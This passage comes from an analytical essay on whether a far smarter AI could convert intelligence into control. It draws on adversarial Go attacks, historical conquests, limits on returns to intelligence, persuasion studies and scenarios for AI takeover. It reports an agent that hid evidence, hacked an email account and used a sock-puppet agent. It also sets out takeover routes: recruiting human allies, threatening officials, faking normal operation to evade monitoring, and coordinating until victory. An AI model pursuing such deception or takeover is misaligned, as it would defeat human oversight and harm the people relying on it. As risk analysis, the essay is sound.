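Handicaps in Go give similar evidence. The weaker player places extra stones on the board before the game starts, with more stones for a larger difference in rank. *Estimating the Handicap Effect in the Go Game* (2016) found that among human players the usual number is too small when the difference is large, so the stronger player still tends to win. The people who set the handicaps apparently underestimated how many stones a large gap in skill is worth.

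But research on Go also shows that a player far stronger than any human can have weaknesses that a poor player can exploit. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. It won more than 97% of its games, although KataGo was searching deeply enough to beat any person. The new program played Go badly, and human amateurs easily defeated it. It beat KataGo by steering the game into positions where KataGo did not detect that a large ring-shaped group of its own stones was in danger. Human experts learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help.

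Amateurs beat the new program, the new program beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle, because under the Elo formula a player who beats KataGo must be stronger than the players KataGo beats.

The weakness was also hard to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences. Extra training on the dangerous positions stopped the original attack completely, but after some retraining the attacker won 92% of its games. After nine rounds of alternately improving the attack and the defence, a new attacker still won 81% of its games, with less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program. The third defence, a Go program with a different type of neural network, lost to the same kind of trick. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original one, which people find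 easy to understand and defend against.

These results give people some reason for hope, since a machine that outperforms them on average might still have a flaw they could exploit. But the attackers could practise as often as they liked against a copy of KataGo that did not change or learn from its defeats, and people might not have that advantage in a real conflict. AI companies have this kind of access to their own systems before they release them, so that is the best time to look for weaknesses. A machine that had copies of the software people rely on could search it for weaknesses in the same way.

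### The Spanish in Mexico and Peru

Small groups have sometimes taken control of large societies. In its reply to Cegłowski, MIRI argues that even small differences in technology have often given one group of people a decisive advantage over another. Yudkowsky and Soares use the Spanish conquistadors as their example.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, when the Aztec Empire had several million people. His men had steel swords and armour, guns, crossbows and a few horses, which were new to Mexico. Even so, in June 1520 the people of the capital, Tenochtitlan, drove the Spanish out and killed hundreds of them. The survivors escaped to Tlaxcala, a longtime enemy state of the Aztecs that had already joined Cortés. Later that year smallpox reached Tenochtitlan, where it killed the new emperor and a large part of the population. When Cortés besieged and captured the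 city in 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards and probably more than 50,000 local allies.

Weapons and surprise mattered more in Peru. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men invited the Inca emperor Atahualpa to a meeting at Cajamarca, ambushed his mostly unarmed attendants, killed thousands of them and took him prisoner. No Spanish soldier died, although an army of tens of thousands was camped nearby. An epidemic, probably of smallpox, had already helped the Spanish by killing the previous emperor and setting off a civil war between his sons. After the ambush, several peoples who resented Inca rule sided with the Spanish and helped them hold what they had taken.

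Weapons, disease and allies each made the others more effective, so nobody can say what percentage of the result came from each. Cortés's weapons, for example, made him worth joining, and smallpox deaths weakened the governments that might have stopped him. But the record shows that in Mexico weapons without enough allies led to defeat, and that a tiny force could beat a huge one when it captured the ruler by surprise and found many people who wanted a change of government.

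The conquests are weaker evidence for premise 5 than they first seem, for two reasons. First, the Spanish had the same kind of brain as the people they conquered, so their advantage came from technology that others had developed over centuries and from immunity to diseases that they did not know how to use as weapons. Second, the famous expeditions are the ones that succeeded. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into the interior of Florida with weapons similar to those of the successful expeditions, and only four survived.

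Still, unlike chess, the conquests show how a small force can grow by recruiting from the other side. A machine could try this with money, technology or promises, and would not need to persuade everyone. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to join the Spanish, who seemed useful against their Aztec enemies, but they did not expect Spain to rule the whole region.

### What board games leave out

Chess may understate how large a disadvantage a superintelligence could overcome. titotal notes that the real world, unlike chess, has secret information, new technology and betrayal, all of which favour the more intelligent side. Chess players also take turns, so a program that thinks 10,000 times as fast as its opponent still has to wait for the opponent's move. In the real world, a fast machine could act thousands of times before anyone replied.

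Other differences make chess too favourable to the machine. The rules are fixed and fully known, so a program can play millions of practice games exactly like the real one. Nobody can practise taking over a country in this way, and a simulation would leave out details that might ruin the plan. A chess program can also start a new game immediately after losing, whereas a machine caught trying to seize power might not get another chance.

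In chess, both sides also start at the same moment with their pieces in place, and the machine is guaranteed its turn. In the real world, people have been building armies, courts and police forces for centuries, and they could switch off a machine they suspected before it acted, unless it had already prepared in secret.

A final difference is that people facing a dangerous AI would be free to use other AIs, whereas Kaufman's prize rules disqualified anyone who showed signs of using a chess program. An ordinary player with an extra rook and Stockfish's advice would almost certainly beat Leela. Similarly, titotal suggests that a less intelligent AI on people's side might be enough to defeat a much smarter one that had fewer resources. This would work only if people could trust the weaker AI to give honest advice and could act on it in time.

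## Where more intelligence stops helping

A careful ten-year-old can play noughts and crosses perfectly. Perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw, so a mind with an IQ of 3,000 could only draw against that child. The game has no headroom, which is the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. Chess has a lot of headroom, and even the best chess programs can still improve.

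Headroom is also small when a task is so hard that nobody could do it well, such as guessing the next toss of a fair coin. Even with plenty of headroom, returns to intelligence can be poor if each further gain takes far more thought or depends on something besides thought. The table gives five reasons why returns fall, with a rough estimate of what a thousandfold improvement would add in each example.

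| Why returns fall | Example | Thousandfold improvement in | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People already play perfectly | Noughts and crosses | Thinking speed | Nothing |
| Small errors grow | A forecast whose errors double every two days | Measurement | 20 days of forecast |
| The computation grows too fast | Trying every combination of some items | Computing speed | 10 more items |
| The answer needs a trial | A drug that took 18 months to design | Thinking speed | At most 18 months saved |
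| Other people must agree | Changing someone's political opinion | Computation used in training | About 5 points on a 100-point scale |

Few tasks are as simple as noughts and crosses, but the best people come close to perfection at some harder ones. Marion Tinsley, the strongest draughts player of the twentieth century, lost only about seven games in 45 years. In 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that draughts, like noughts and crosses, is a draw with perfect play, so a superintelligence could have gained very little against Tinsley. It could have gained more against ordinary players by setting traps, as the chess engine Leela does.

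### Errors that double

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of every particle and every force, and could therefore calculate the whole future. No real mind could do this, because every measurement has some error, and in a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. If the error starts at *e*₀ and doubles every *T* days, then after *t* days it is *e*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*). A forecast stays useful until the error reaches some limit *L*, which happens after

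*t* = *T* × log₂(*L*/*e*₀)

Suppose a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.5°C, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 8°C. The error can double four times, so the forecast is good for eight days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely allows about ten more doublings, because 2^10 is 1,024, and extends the forecast to 28 days. A further thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days. A forecast for a particular day a year ahead would need measurements more than 10^53 times as precise as the original ones.

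The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict than this. Errors in small features such as single clouds double within hours and then spread to larger features. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that detailed forecasts would therefore fail after two or three weeks, however good the measurements were. Forecasters have gained about one day of useful forecast per decade, while their computers became many thousands of times faster.

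Chaos limits forecasting more than it limits control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the three-body problem (working out how three objects move under one another's gravity) as an example of something that even very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than people can. Prediction is hard because small changes in the objects' motion can grow into large ones. But in the 1980s, NASA engineers used this sensitivity to send an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet that it could never have reached by rocket power alone. They steered it with small engine burns and repeated passes by the Moon. This worked because they kept measuring its position and correcting its course.

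A machine that wanted power would likewise not have to foresee every event of the next ten years. It could make a plan, watch what happened and adjust. But it would need continued access to the system it was steering, and people in a human society, unlike the comet, would also watch what happened and adjust.

### Problems that outgrow the computer

Some questions have a definite answer and need no further data, but take too long to compute. There are about a billion (2^30) ways to choose which of 30 items to pack, and each extra item doubles the number. If a computer can just manage to try every combination of 30 items, one a thousand times faster can manage only 40.

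Intelligence doesn't speed up guessing a random password, because the password has no pattern to discover. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that available computing power limits how fast anyone can guess one. A password of 12 random keyboard characters has about 5 × 10^23 possibilities, so finding it at a trillion guesses a second would take about 8,600 years on average.

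Most problems do have patterns, and the theory places much weaker limits on what intelligence can achieve with these. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every town on a list and returns home. No known method solves every case quickly, and computer scientists widely believe that none exists, but that belief concerns the worst cases. In 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip, although the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. A delivery company doesn't need the shortest route, and good programs find one within a few percent of it almost at once.

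Experts can also misjudge how much computation a problem needs. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, the former physicist von Hippel (2026) describes challenging AI companies to do a calculation from his old field that he expected to be computationally hard. Physicists calculate what happens when particles collide by adding up corrections called loops, and each further loop takes far more work. Von Hippel chose a computation over a proof because nobody knows how hard a new idea is to find until someone finds it, whereas computation "felt more solid". Claude completed the nine-loop calculation a month later. One success is weak evidence about problems in general, but it is a reason to distrust arguments that a machine could not do something merely because the known methods are slow.

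Lohn describes stronger barriers. Programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that a piece of software is secure, and then even a superintelligence could not break it directly. But the proof assumes, for example, that the hardware works correctly, so defenders still have to protect the hardware. Most encryption in use has no such proof. Experts believe it is difficult to break, but a much better mathematician might show that they are wrong.

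### Amodei's limiting factors

The best-known account of what limits the usefulness of intelligence is Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). It borrows an idea from economics, that adding more of one input helps little when another has run out. For example, an air force with no spare planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Amodei suggests thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, and lists five factors that could limit them: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, the need for human consent, and the laws of physics.

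Particle physicists are clever and have many theories, but they have too little accelerator data to choose among them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

He is nevertheless very optimistic about biology. He imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that they would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He reasons that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, typically a new way to measure or alter living things. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have been made sooner. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune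 system of bacteria, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

The CRISPR example benefits from hindsight, since biologists in the 1980s knew many odd facts about bacteria and could not tell which would matter. Amodei himself is very skeptical that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and cells and animals grow at their own speed.

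### More ideas than anyone can test

Surveys since then suggest that experiments are becoming the scarce input. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 British and American scientists, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall (2026) reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. Among the scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's output.

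The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI. A backlog can also grow while discovery speeds up. If a laboratory used to have 10 ideas a year and test all of them, and now has 30 and tests 15, its backlog grows by 15 a year even though it tests 50% more ideas than before. Whether it discovers more depends on how well it chooses which ideas to test.

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions with Claude and modelled a future in which AI does all the non-physical work. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the study, output in that future would be 15 to 16 times the present level in fields such as computing and mathematics, but only three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science. Scientists in the laboratory fields spend about 40% of their time on physical work,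 so if everything else took no time, the same scientist could finish 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as many projects. Anthropic's figure is somewhat higher, in a model that holds the research budget constant instead of the scientist's hours.

Three to four times is well short of the tenfold speedup that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects. Much of the difference comes from what each estimate counts. The model mostly counts how many projects scientists finish, and does not fully allow for better hypotheses. Amodei expects the gain to come from better hypotheses and new techniques that make later experiments more informative. He also expects machines to direct laboratory robots. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford who builds virtual laboratories, told Hall that robots can so far do only limited kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

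Fields differ most in how easily scientists can check an answer. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that AI will speed up each field only as far as people can remove the bottleneck in checking. Mathematicians can use a computer to check their answers, but biologists need laboratory experiments to test a prediction about what a protein does.

### A drug designed by AI

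Drug development shows how long such checks can take. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a target for a drug against lung scarring and to design the drug, rentosertib, in about 18 months. The company first gave the drug to volunteers in late 2021, and dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, usually the last stage before approval, in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. That would make more than eight years of testing, including the gaps between trials. If finding the target and designing the drug had taken no time, patients would get the drug only about 18 months sooner.

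Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Trial size does depend heavily on how well the drug works. To detect an effect reliably, researchers need about 16/*d*² patients in each group, where *d* is the average benefit divided by the standard deviation of patients' results. A trial of a weak drug (*d* = 0.2) needs 400 patients per group, while a trial of a strong one (*d* = 0.8) needs 25. COVID vaccines worked very well, and regulators approved them within about a year. So besides speeding up the design work, a smarter designer could shorten the trials by inventing a better drug.

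Drug safety testing is hard to speed up with more intelligence. If a drug kills one patient in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one death, however well the drug works. If a harm takes five years to appear, they have to follow patients for at least that long. Only a very good model of the human body could replace that wait, and building one would take a lot of data from human bodies.

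### Thinking and physical work as partners

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu extend this pattern to the whole economy. They divide production into intelligence, which covers everything people can do remotely, and physical work. The elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can replace another. If it is below 1, the inputs are complements, like a cook and a recipe, and output depends mostly on the scarcer one. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, and plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other.

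The table uses a simplified version of their model with invented numbers. Physical work stays at 1 while intelligence, *I*, increases. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is 2*I*/(1 + *I*). With an elasticity of 2, it is ((1 + √*I*)/2)².

| Intelligence | Output if complements | Output if substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | about 250,000 |

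If thinking and physical work are complements, a million times as much intelligence only doubles output. Output follows a curve of the same shape as the multiplier *a*/(1 + *a*), under which a machine with less than half of humanity's resources always loses. Premise 5, that the machine's advantage outweighs what humans start with, would then fail unless the machine also gained physical resources.

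Kording and Marinescu assume that thinking and physical work are complements. Their elasticity is a figure for workers and machines in manufacturing, which may not apply to a kind of intelligence that has never existed. They also cite the Swedish finding that cognitive ability levels off among top earners, but the larger Finnish and Norwegian studies did not find this. Their main point still holds despite these objections. People who expect AI to bring explosive growth must believe either that thinking can replace most physical work or that machines will rapidly multiply the physical side too. Amodei believes something like the latter. He expects other inputs to limit AI at first, but expects AI to find ways around most of those limits over time. A machine that designed good robots, and factories to build them, would raise the limit in the second column of the table. How fast it could do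 so depends on how quickly people and existing machines could build the first few factories.

### Changing people's minds

Many plans also need other people's agreement. Amodei gives nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators as examples of useful technologies that rules or misplaced fears have held back. Such rules hold back only agents that obey them. A machine that ignored the law could skip drug approval, but it would still not know whether the drug worked. To get willing help, it would have to persuade, pay or deceive someone.

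In a 2025 study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, about 26,000 Americans read short political messages, most of them written by 24 language models of very different sizes. Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns, and the largest were barely better than models a fraction of their size. Most of the larger models' advantage came from writing coherently and staying on topic. The leading models already did this almost perfectly, so they had little room to improve at it.

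The other study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested conversations instead of single messages. Almost 77,000 people in Britain each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model raised its persuasive effect by about 1.6 points. If that trend continued, a thousandfold increase would add about 5 points.

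Other changes mattered more than size. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it to pack its arguments with facts made it 27% more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, released months apart and presumably about the same size, differed by about 3.5 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. With everything set for maximum persuasion, opinions shifted by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

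These results count against the idea that a much smarter machine could talk anyone into anything. A shift of 16 points is large for a short conversation, but it would leave most firm opponents opposed. The most effective technique was to offer more information, which has to stop working once people can't take in any more.

The experiments cover only part of what persuasion could do for a machine that wanted power. The participants talked to a stranger for a few minutes about politics, and none of the models could offer money, make threats, impersonate a colleague or build trust over a year. No model in the study was far better than people at understanding people, so the trend might change with one that was. A machine would also not need to convince everybody. If it contacted a million people and one in 1,000 agreed to help, it would gain 1,000 helpers. But if one in 100 reported the approach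 to the police, there would also be 10,000 reports. Mass persuasion therefore suits a machine that can pass for an ordinary business much better than one that has to keep its existence secret.

### Ways around the limits

Defenders of the argument from intelligence to power often reply that a smarter agent would find another way to reach its goal. Lohn thinks a machine is more likely to find a way to make the assumptions behind a mathematical limit false than to break a true limit. For example, a clever thief would send the owner of the random password a fake login page, or bribe someone who can reset it, rather than spend 8,600 years guessing it.

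This works because the thief wants what is behind the password, and guessing is only one way to get it. Similarly, a farmer who can't learn whether it will rain on a given day next year can build a greenhouse. But the greenhouse takes steel, money and perhaps a permit, and the bribe takes money and a willing employee. Getting around a limit on thinking usually takes resources or other people's cooperation. A machine that is just starting out has few such options compared with one that already has plenty of both, so the reply can't by itself explain how a machine would get its first resources.

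A smarter scientist could also run better experiments. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 chemicals kills a certain germ, and each test takes a month. Testing them one at a time would take about 500 months on average. Testing a mixture of half of them, and then repeatedly halving whichever group contains the right one, would take ten months. If the scientist instead numbered the chemicals in binary, they could test ten mixtures at once, each containing every chemical with a 1 in a particular position. The mixtures that worked would show which digits of the right chemical's number are 1s, which identifies it after one month.

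Good experimental design cut the time needed from 500 months to one, without faster germs. This supports Amodei's view that intelligence can save a great deal of experimental time. But each test gives only a yes or a no, so no method can always pick out one chemical from 1,000 with fewer than ten tests, and the tests still take a month. This design also works only if the chemicals don't interfere with one another and the tests are reliable, and neither is safe to assume in biology.

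The remaining reply is that a machine needs only to outdo its rivals, which it could do while falling far short of perfection. Suppose an energy trader forecasts prices only slightly better than everyone else, and wins 51% of even bets. Over 10,000 bets of $1 each, the expected profit is $200, with a standard deviation of about $100, so the chance of finishing ahead is about 98%. A slight edge is therefore enough to make money reliably even in a field where nobody can predict much, provided that the bets are small, numerous and independent, and that others keep taking the other side.

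An attempt to seize control is closer to a single large bet, and the same slight edge would give a machine only a 51% chance of success. Where returns to intelligence are low, the machine could still become rich through many small gains, but it would have much less reason to risk everything on one attempt.

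## When an advantage becomes decisive

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. This was one of the largest leads in the history of war, but it did not give the United States control of the world. The country had only about 50 bombs as late as 1948, Soviet spies shortened the lead by stealing designs, and American leaders did not want another world war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The United States did not attack, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

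Premise 6 is that the machine would gain lasting control, which the United States did not. Whether the machine could do so depends on how far ahead it is, how long it stays ahead, what it has access to, and whether its opponents notice and unite.

### People with AI tools

The machine's opponents would have AI too, so comparing it with an unaided person exaggerates its lead. Grace gives the example of an AI agent that makes pictures, which would have been far faster than an artist in 2015 but hardly faster than one using an image generator in late 2022. If people keep getting tools as capable as the best agents, the agents may never have an overwhelming lead.

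Grace thinks agents would still have some advantages. Developers may be unable to build certain abilities into a tool. An agent also knows the final goal at every step, while a tool handles only part of the job. An agent can also use its own abilities more smoothly, just as someone good at mental arithmetic compares more prices in a supermarket than someone who has to take out a calculator. That advantage matters less when buying a house, because anyone can spare the time to use a calculator. Grace therefore expects agents to be well ahead in quick exchanges and fast-changing strategic situations, but perhaps not in large, slow tasks such as advanced science.

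The strategic situation in a cyberattack changes quickly, so AI agents could be well ahead of humans in the kind of fight that would decide a conflict. People also need their AI tools to keep working for them, and Cold Takes warns that AIs, including the ones people rely on for help, might coordinate against humans.

### Is a gap of 100 IQ points enough?

According to the 2026 proposal for extending the IQ scale to machines, a side with an advantage of about 100 points would reliably win a conflict, and an AI with an IQ of 250 could probably take over the world if its aims were bad. The table compares these claims with the proposal's own S-shaped curve, on which the chance of solving a typical problem rises from 10% to 90% over 50 points.

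| Difficulty of the problem | Expert with an IQ of 150 | AI with an IQ of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.8% | almost 100% |
| 150 | 50% | 99.98% |
| 200 | 1.2% | 98.8% |
| 250 | 0.02% | 50% |
| 300 | almost 0% | 1.2% |

If the conflict depends on solving problems of difficulty 200, the AI nearly always wins. But only problems of difficulty 175 to 225 give the AI at least a 90% chance of success and the expert at most a 10% chance. Both sides can do an easy task such as switching off a server, so whoever reaches the switch first wins. The claim that the AI has a decisive advantage therefore assumes that the smarter side chooses which problems decide the conflict, and an AI under suspicion may not get to choose.

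The claim also assumes that both sides start with comparable resources. If the odds of solving problems carried over to games, a 100-point gap would equal about 1,530 Elo points, less than a missing rook was worth in titotal's games against Stockfish. A machine that exploited mistakes as well as the chess engine Leela does could overcome a larger handicap, but an AI that begins as software on someone else's computer has a far greater disadvantage than a missing rook.

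The number of minds working on a problem also matters. More than three million people have an IQ of at least 150. If 100 of them worked independently on a problem of difficulty 200, there would be a 71% chance that at least one solved it. In practice, many of them would try the same ideas, and they would have to recognise the right answer. The AI could also run many copies of itself. If people had help from a trustworthy AI with an IQ of 200, the 250-point AI would be only 50 points ahead, which is too small a gap to give it such a one-sided advantage on typical problems.

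So an advantage of 100 IQ points could be decisive in favourable conditions, but not in all. If it is, a mind would not need an IQ of 3,000, and proof that physics rules out such an IQ would not make people much safer. At the proposal's rate, an IQ of 250 takes only three orders of magnitude more effective compute than an IQ of 100, compared with 58 for an IQ of 3,000.

### How long a lead lasts

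Many people who expect one project to win think a small lead would grow. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect AI to take over AI research, so that the project with the best AI also improves fastest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that a lead of "mere months could be decisive".

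A lead of months could matter even if it did not grow longer. Suppose two projects follow the same path, six months apart. The table shows how many IQ points ahead the leader would be at different rates of progress, counting each tenfold increase in effective compute as 50 points.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Leader's advantage in effective compute | Leader's advantage in IQ points |
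|---|---|---|
| 10-fold, the recent rate | 3-fold | 25 |
| 1,000-fold | 32-fold | 75 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 1,000-fold | 150 |

The bottom row uses Redwood Research's median estimate of progress in the first year after AI automates AI research. At that speed, a six-month lead would exceed the 100 points in the proposal, while a project would need a two-year lead at the recent rate. If progress slowed because good ideas were running out, the second project would catch up.

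A rival can also catch up by stealing the leader's work. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" have been inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He says the intruders had enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He thinks fixing the problem would take months, possibly six to twelve.

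Stealing an AI could shorten one company's or country's lead over another, but it would not reduce AI's lead over people, because the thief would run the same AI somewhere else. Weak security therefore makes it less likely that one project will dominate the rest, but also makes it harder for anyone to slow down.

The leader also needs time to turn a discovery into power. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938 but did not test an atomic bomb until 1945, as Wu (2022) points out in a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*. Wu adds that rivals need only enough strength to resist the leader, which usually takes less time to build than equal strength. An AI whose weapon was software could move much faster.

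### Money, machines and trusted positions

Most ways of gaining power require things that people now control, and Grace thinks people have good reason not to hand them over. An employer can't check what an AI system values. Even a system that works perfectly is risky to employ if nobody can verify that it will keep working that way. Where trust matters, Grace expects many jobs to go to people with simpler tools, even if an AI agent would do the work slightly better.

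Whether employers are this careful depends on who would pay for a betrayal. Suppose an AI agent saves a company $1 million a year but has a 1% chance each year of doing $200 million of damage. The expected damage is $2 million a year, which is more than the agent saves. But if 90% of the damage would fall on other people, the company's own expected loss is only $200,000 a year, and it can expect to profit from using the agent. Distrust therefore protects society much less than it would if every company paid for the harm it caused.

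Cold Takes expects companies to take such risks on a large scale. AI systems would advise on big decisions and perhaps operate cars, robots and military drones, simply because this is profitable. If the systems wanted to take over, their main weakness would be that people could shut down their servers. So they would need what the essay calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run servers and factories without interference.

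The essay suggests several ways AIs could get a headquarters. They could give human allies ideas for making money and ask them to rent property and servers, which would officially belong to the humans. They could threaten an important person, or promise that person better treatment after the takeover. They could also exploit security flaws in a company's servers to make its AI systems appear to be doing their normal work while they did something else. Humans might then leave the headquarters alone if the AIs there could do enough damage when attacked, as many small countries are left alone today.

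Each step is possible, and criminals already take several of them. But every added ally, rented building and faked report is one more thing somebody could discover.

### Whether people notice and unite

In a 2026 safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share software, to complete its task. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Christiano's account that, when people got in the way, the agent hid evidence of what it had done, hacked the email of the person who maintained the code, and created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable.

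The incident shows that current systems will sometimes deceive people to get past an obstacle. The agent was pursuing an assigned task, not trying to gain power. The institute was studying its behavior, and people discovered the deception. A more able system might leave fewer traces.

Cold Takes expects warning signs of this kind but doubts they would be enough. It compares a takeover to a revolution. People who hate their government mostly avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail, but join in quickly once they see others rising up. AI systems might likewise cause scattered trouble for years, none of it serious enough to make the world give up AI, and act together only when they could win.

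Governments might be quicker to act against one another. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state close to building superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival whether it kept control of the machine or lost it. Rivals would therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project, with anything from a cyberattack on the training process to a missile strike on a data center. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

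History gives some reason to doubt that rivals would stop a project before it gained a decisive advantage. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Rivals would also have to know that a project was close to success, and satellite images that reveal a new data center would not reveal a better algorithm running in an old one.

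### Four routes to control

Writers who expect AI to gain a decisive advantage disagree about the source of that advantage. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a single mind that outwits everyone. Because it starts with little, it needs to be far more intelligent than humans.

A Cold Takes essay argues that AI systems could gain a decisive advantage through numbers, without being smarter than humans. Training an AI system takes much more computation than running it, so the essay estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could research how to run more copies on each one. The essay compares them to a huge,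 fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization over the internet, who would be a threat even with ordinary IQs.

In the scenario Patel prefers, automated firms outcompete people in normal markets without anyone having to plan a takeover. Firms run by AI would have lower costs, reinvest their profits, and end up owning most of the economy. This could take decades, and governments could tax the firms or require human owners. But a government that depended on those firms for most of its revenue and for its defence might find them hard to refuse.

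In the last scenario, a state uses AI for military dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. An AI cyberweapon that could destroy a country's infrastructure would give a state great power over its enemies, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would remove their ability to retaliate, for example through sensors that located every nuclear submarine and a missile defence that stopped whatever survived a first strike.

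| Route | Source of the advantage | Needs far more than human intelligence? | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mind outwits everyone | Better plans and inventions | Yes | Early discovery, or a rival AI almost as able |
| Many copies outnumber people | Numbers, speed and coordination | No | A shortage of chips, or copies that don't cooperate |
| Automated firms outcompete people | Low costs and reinvested profits | No | Taxes and rules about ownership |
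| A state achieves military dominance | New weapons | Probably not in any single mind | Sabotage, theft or nuclear retaliation |

Only the first route depends on the kind of mind that "IQ 3,000" suggests, so doubts about whether such a mind is possible, or how much its extra intelligence would achieve, don't apply to the other routes in the table. The last route also differs from the others because people end up in charge if they can control their AI. Amadori and colleagues identify control as the main difference between the dominance doctrine and what they call the extinction doctrine, which holds that humans would lose control of a superintelligence no matter who built it.

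### Corporations and the quantity of thought

Grace tests the argument by applying it to corporations. A large company pursues goals that differ from most people's, and it can do things that no individual could. By the same reasoning, corporations would have taken control of the future long ago. They do seek power, and this causes problems, but governments mostly keep those problems within limits.

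Defenders of the argument can reply that companies consist of people, who can resign, leak documents or refuse an order, and that a company cannot copy its best engineer a million times. Grace anticipates some of this and responds that the argument must then include these differences, because intelligence and goals alone do not lead to control.

One corporation did come to rule a large part of the world. By the early 1800s the British East India Company had a private army of more than 200,000 men, most of them Indian, and governed much of India. Its directors were not unusually clever. The company had weapons, money from trade and rivals who often fought one another, and it kept power until the British government took over its territories in 1858. This supports Grace's view that the other conditions matter, but it also shows that a company can take power when those conditions are met.

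Grace also asks how much thinking the AI systems would do in total. If their combined ability only slightly exceeded that of one genius, they probably could not take over the world. If it equalled that of a million human civilizations, they probably could. Only thinking that served the systems' own aims would count towards a takeover. Suppose there are 300 million copies, one in ten has aims of its own, and each of those can spend 1% of its time on these aims unnoticed. That equals 300,000 copies working full time on a takeover, about three times the workforce of the Manhattan Project. With three million copies, the figure would be 3,000.

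Grace expects that a long period with only a little advanced AI would give people time to learn how to manage it. The comparison with revolutions suggests a weakness in this view. If the copies have the same aims and see the same opportunity, the share of their thinking that goes into a takeover could jump from 1% to 100% in a day.

### No sure winning move

The writer and neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks that a lone superintelligence would lose to humanity. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, he imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which one agent has to defeat every nation without dying. He compares it to the strategy game StarCraft, where he thinks a superintelligence would win from an equal start, but the best human players would consistently beat it if they started 30 seconds earlier. The real world is like a game in which humanity has already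 covered the map with bases and the machine has a single worker. Hoel concludes that no strategy consistently wins from that position, however clever the player.

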